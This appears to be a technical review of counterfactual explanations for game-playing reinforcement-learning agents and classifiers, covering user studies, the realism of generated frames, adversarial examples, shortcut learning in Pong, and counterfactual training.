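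The real frames didn't help people find the flawed agent. The drop from 63% to 47% isn't significant (p = 0.143), so we can't conclude that they did harm, although the number of people who couldn't tell the agents apart rose from two to seven. (One passage of the paper reports a significant improvement for this group, but the paper's own table contradicts it.)

Someone who guessed both the agent and the flaw at random would be right 12.5% of the time, so 17%, or five people out of 30, is hardly better than guessing. However, before the explanations, none of the 60 participants got both right, while random guessing would have produced seven or eight who did, so people weren't guessing at random to begin with. The videos probably made it look as if both agents could see their ships, and the explanations had to overcome this impression.

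### Why real frames did worse

The recorded frames were often so different from the original that viewers couldn't tell which change mattered. One participant in this group wrote that they weren't sure how the changed frame related to the decision to move or shoot.

The search also measured closeness in the agent's latent space instead of on the screen. The flawed agent can't see its ship, so two screens that differ only in the ship's position have the same latent state, and the search may return one with the ship somewhere else. In one of the paper's examples the ship moves, which hides the flaw that people were looking for. In CSE's frames for this agent, the ship never moved.

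The nearest-neighbour frames therefore came from real play, but nothing made them compatible with the original scene.

The study doesn't isolate this cause, because Olson and colleagues also chose the counterfactual actions differently for the two groups. To show each method at its best, they picked the action that required the largest change in the WAE's code for CSE, and the action with the closest match for the recorded frames. Both groups had extra time with the task, so that can't explain the difference.

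The highlights may have mattered more than the quality of the generated images. When Olson and colleagues asked people which part of each explanation they had used, the most common answer in the CSE group was "mostly highlights" (34% of 600 responses). Highlights can show where something changed even if the generator rendered it badly.

CSE's success is surprising because, when Huber and colleagues tested its frames on the same flawed agent, the agent took the intended action about as often as expected by chance. The researchers suggest that people only had to notice which object never changed. CSE's frames can help people notice this even when the frames are wrong about what would make the agent act differently.

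### Understanding an agent's strategy

Huber and colleagues wanted a harder task than spotting a defect. They used the three Pacman agents from their validity tests. Different rewards had led one agent to focus on blue ghosts, one on power pills and one on survival.

Participants saw five important moments from each agent's play and chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. They got a point for choosing the right object without any wrong ones, and choosing Pacman did not affect the score. The maximum was 3 points, and someone who picked one object other than Pacman at random for each agent would average 0.6.

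| Explanation | Participants | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original frames only) | 30 | 0.80 |
| CSE | 28 | 1.18 |
| GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 1.65 |

GANterfactual-RL did significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.001) and better than CSE (p = 0.038), though the second result wouldn't remain significant after a standard correction for three comparisons.

Huber and colleagues predicted that CSE would do worse than no explanation, because its frames so rarely lead to the intended action. They used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction, and got p = 0.953. A one-tailed test in the opposite direction would give about 0.05, but they would have picked that direction after seeing the data. A two-tailed test, which allows for both directions, would give roughly 0.09. CSE may well have helped, but a new study would have to confirm it.

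Huber and colleagues recruited 30 people for each group, then excluded seven from the GANterfactual-RL group, two from the CSE group and none from the group without explanations. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the counterfactual states, which couldn't apply to the group without explanations. The remaining participants in the GANterfactual-RL group may therefore have been more careful than those in the other two groups.

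Better understanding didn't help people choose between agents. Neither kind of explanation made them significantly better at picking the agent that would score more points or survive longer. Huber and colleagues think this choice also requires knowledge of the game. People often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but an aggressive agent can get more points by eating blue ghosts.

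The explanations didn't make people more satisfied either. On a five-point scale, satisfaction in the first task averaged 3.77 without explanations and 3.20 with CSE, a significant difference. The GANterfactual-RL group wasn't significantly more satisfied than either other group, and participants in both explanation groups complained about visual artifacts.

None of this shows how much realism contributed, because GANterfactual-RL also produces the intended action much more often than CSE. That difference alone could explain its higher scores.

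### Testing a realism constraint on its own

*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) came closer to testing realism by itself, although it used a simple prediction model instead of an agent. In its game, participants ran a zoo for aliens and chose how many leaves from each of five plants to feed them. The model's output determined whether the pack of aliens grew or shrank. After every second round, players saw which meals would have worked better.

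In a study by Kuhl and colleagues, one group saw the smallest change to their own meal that would have given a better result, while the other group saw only meals from the model's training data. The researchers expected the second group to learn more because these examples would show them what the data looked like.

Instead, among the 74 people in the analysis, those who saw the smallest changes had significantly larger packs in the last two of the 12 rounds. The groups didn't differ in how useful they found the explanations or in how well they could name the plants that mattered.

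Kuhl and colleagues suggest that people learn more easily from an alternative that is close to what they did. Requiring realism can only work against this. If P is the set of realistic alternatives and d measures distance, then

min d(x, x') over x' in P ≥ min d(x, x') over all x'

because the closest alternative overall may not be in P. The nearest-neighbour frames in Space Invaders, which also had to come from recorded data, are an extreme case.

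However, the zoo is a poor test of impossible states. Kuhl and colleagues removed some of the training data so that the two kinds of explanation would differ, but the meals missing from the data were still possible. The players were also new to this world and didn't know what was normal in it, whereas a Pacman player who sees a maze without Pacman knows that something is wrong.

People don't always prefer the closest alternative. In a pilot study of 20 people for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), the explanations participants preferred matched those chosen for closeness in only 64% of cases.

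### Changes that flip an action but explain nothing

Closeness is a bad guide by itself because of *adversarial examples*, inputs with tiny changes that alter a network's decision but mean nothing to a person. A simple way to make one is to move every pixel a small amount η in whichever direction favours the counterfactual action a':

x' = x − η · sign(∇L(x, a'))

Here L is a loss that is small when the network scores a' above the other actions, and the sign function keeps only the direction of change for each pixel.

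CSE's Atari agent takes four frames of 80 by 80 pixels as input, or 25,600 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the gap between two actions' scores were a linear function of these numbers, with weights of average size 0.05. Changing every pixel by 1/255, one step of brightness, could then shift the gap by 25,600 × 0.05 / 255, or about 5. This invisible change is enough to overturn a preference of 99% to 1%. Real networks aren't linear, but they can behave almost linearly over such small changes.

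In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) point out that an image altered in ways people can't see often changes the decision and stays close to the original, so it fails only one of the usual requirements for a counterfactual, plausibility. This is probably the best argument for realism. People can interpret a missing alien because they know what aliens do in the game, but they can't interpret 25,600 invisible changes. A generator that has learned what real images look like makes such changes harder to produce.

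Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that a realistic image can still be adversarial. A classifier may react to some ordinary detail in a way that doesn't reflect how it behaves in general, and a search restricted to realistic images can still exploit this. To address this, they train a smoother copy of the classifier and use it to guide the search, which then tends to ignore such quirks. They still check each result on the original classifier.

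Bender and colleagues also warn against always making the smallest change. If a face is on the border between "smiling" and "serious", faint changes to unrelated pixels can alter the decision, but a clear change to the mouth explains more. CSE's search may have the same weakness if it stops as soon as the counterfactual action becomes the most probable, since almost any small change can decide a near-tie.

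### What normal play can't show

Some of the most informative situations never come up in normal play. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pong. The enemy's paddle follows the ball, so the heights of the paddle and ball have a correlation above 0.99. Trained agents had learned to rely on the enemy's paddle instead of the ball. When Delfosse and colleagues hid the enemy but let it keep playing, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play, although the ball was still visible.

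Maps of which pixels mattered to the agents had not revealed the problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles. A realistic counterfactual state probably wouldn't reveal it either. If we asked what would make this agent move up, a generator trained on normal play would tend to move the ball and the enemy's paddle up together, because they nearly always move together in its training data. The viewer would naturally conclude that the agent follows the ball.

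A screen with the ball at the top and the enemy at the bottom would reveal the mistake. Anyone who has played Pong would recognise this screen, but it is so rare in recorded play that a constraint based on those recordings would discourage it. The problem here therefore comes from requiring screens to be typical for the agent, not from requiring them to be recognisable to people. A method like STACHE, which changes one variable at a time, could move only the enemy's paddle.

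Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, argue that altering the game is the only way to expose such shortcuts. They changed Atari games in ways that should make them easier or leave the difficulty about the same. For example, in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. They compared several kinds of agents with about 130 people on 15 games. People did better on 13 of the altered games, while even IMPALA, the standard agent that coped best, lost more than half its performance on ten.

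How much this counts against realism depends on what the user wants to know. In ordinary Pong, "follows the ball" and "follows the enemy" predict nearly the same moves, so the misleading explanation would do little harm. But it would matter a lot to someone who wanted to use the agent in a slightly different game.

### What the generator adds

Another objection is that a realistic picture may reflect the generator more than the agent. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) raises this problem for image classifiers, noting that an encoder from outside the classifier can introduce its own biases. It also cites earlier work that puts faithfulness to the model's decisions ahead of plausibility.

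CSE's generator learns to reproduce the average of similar training frames, so its pictures can include anything that tends to accompany an action, whether or not it affects the agent's choice.

A Pacman agent might ignore cherries, even though they tend to be on the screen when it has reason to go up. A counterfactual state for "up" might then contain a cherry, and the viewer would think the agent was pursuing it. CSE's discriminator could make this more likely, because it trains the encoder to discard anything that helps predict the action, including the cherry. The generator would then have to rely on the action distribution to determine whether to draw one.

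### Training the model instead of the explainer

*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *plausible* counterfactuals, which look like real examples of the target class, from *faithful* ones, which fit what the model has learned about that class. The two goals conflict when the model has learned something wrong. A faithful counterfactual should then look wrong, and a method that always produces plausible ones will hide the problem.

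Altmeyer and colleagues therefore change the model, so that its faithful counterfactuals become plausible. During training, they repeatedly pick some examples and search for counterfactuals by gradient descent. The model then learns to reduce

classification error + λ₁ · [score(x') − score(x⁺)] + λ₂ · adversarial error + λ₃ · size penalty

where x' is a counterfactual, x⁺ is a real example of the target class, and the score is the model's logit for that class. The second term lowers the score of the counterfactual and raises that of the real example. If the model accepts nonsense as a member of the class, the search will find it and training will make it less acceptable. Once the counterfactuals resemble real examples, the two effects roughly cancel.

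The adversarial error reuses unfinished counterfactuals from the same search. While the changes are still tiny, the model has to keep giving the original answer. The size penalty keeps the scores from growing without limit.

Altmeyer and colleagues compared small networks trained in this way with conventionally trained ones on nine datasets. They measured plausibility by the average distance between counterfactuals and real examples of the target class, and by the MMD between the two groups. The table gives some of the results:

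| Dataset | Reduction in distance | Reduction in MMD | Validity, conventional | Validity, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentric circles (artificial) | 59% | 94% | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Census data | 0% | 34% | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Credit card defaults | 10% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Handwritten digits | 6% | −70% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average of all nine | 16% | 25% | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The paper's headline reduction in implausibility of "up to 90%" comes from the circles. The typical improvement is much smaller. The negative figure for digits means the MMD got worse, but its standard error is 218 percentage points, so we can conclude almost nothing from it.

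Average validity hardly changed because it nearly doubled on the circles dataset, offsetting a fall from almost 1.00 to 0.90 across the other eight datasets. Altmeyer and colleagues expected some loss, since training removes easy adversarial solutions that the search could otherwise have used, and they say longer searches can recover some of it. The trained models were also much more robust to adversarial attacks.

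Altmeyer and colleagues tried three ways of generating counterfactuals for training. ECCCo, which is designed for faithfulness, generally worked best. REVISE, which searches the latent space of a separate autoencoder to find plausible counterfactuals, often gave smaller improvements and was more likely to make plausibility worse. They argue that a model can't learn much from counterfactuals that depend largely on the quality of another network.

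This supports the worry that a realistic generator can hide a model's mistakes, but the evidence is indirect. The experiment measured how useful the counterfactuals were for training and did not test whether people understood the models better. Altmeyer and colleagues also used ECCCo to generate the counterfactuals for their main evaluation, which could favour models trained with it.

Counterfactual training does not directly help explain an existing agent, because it produces a different one. It also makes a model's counterfactuals resemble the training data, which is a disadvantage when the data contain a misleading pattern. In recorded Pong games, the ball and the enemy's paddle are at similar heights in nearly every example of "up". An agent trained to match those examples would give more plausible counterfactuals, but it might still be tracking the enemy's paddle instead of the ball.
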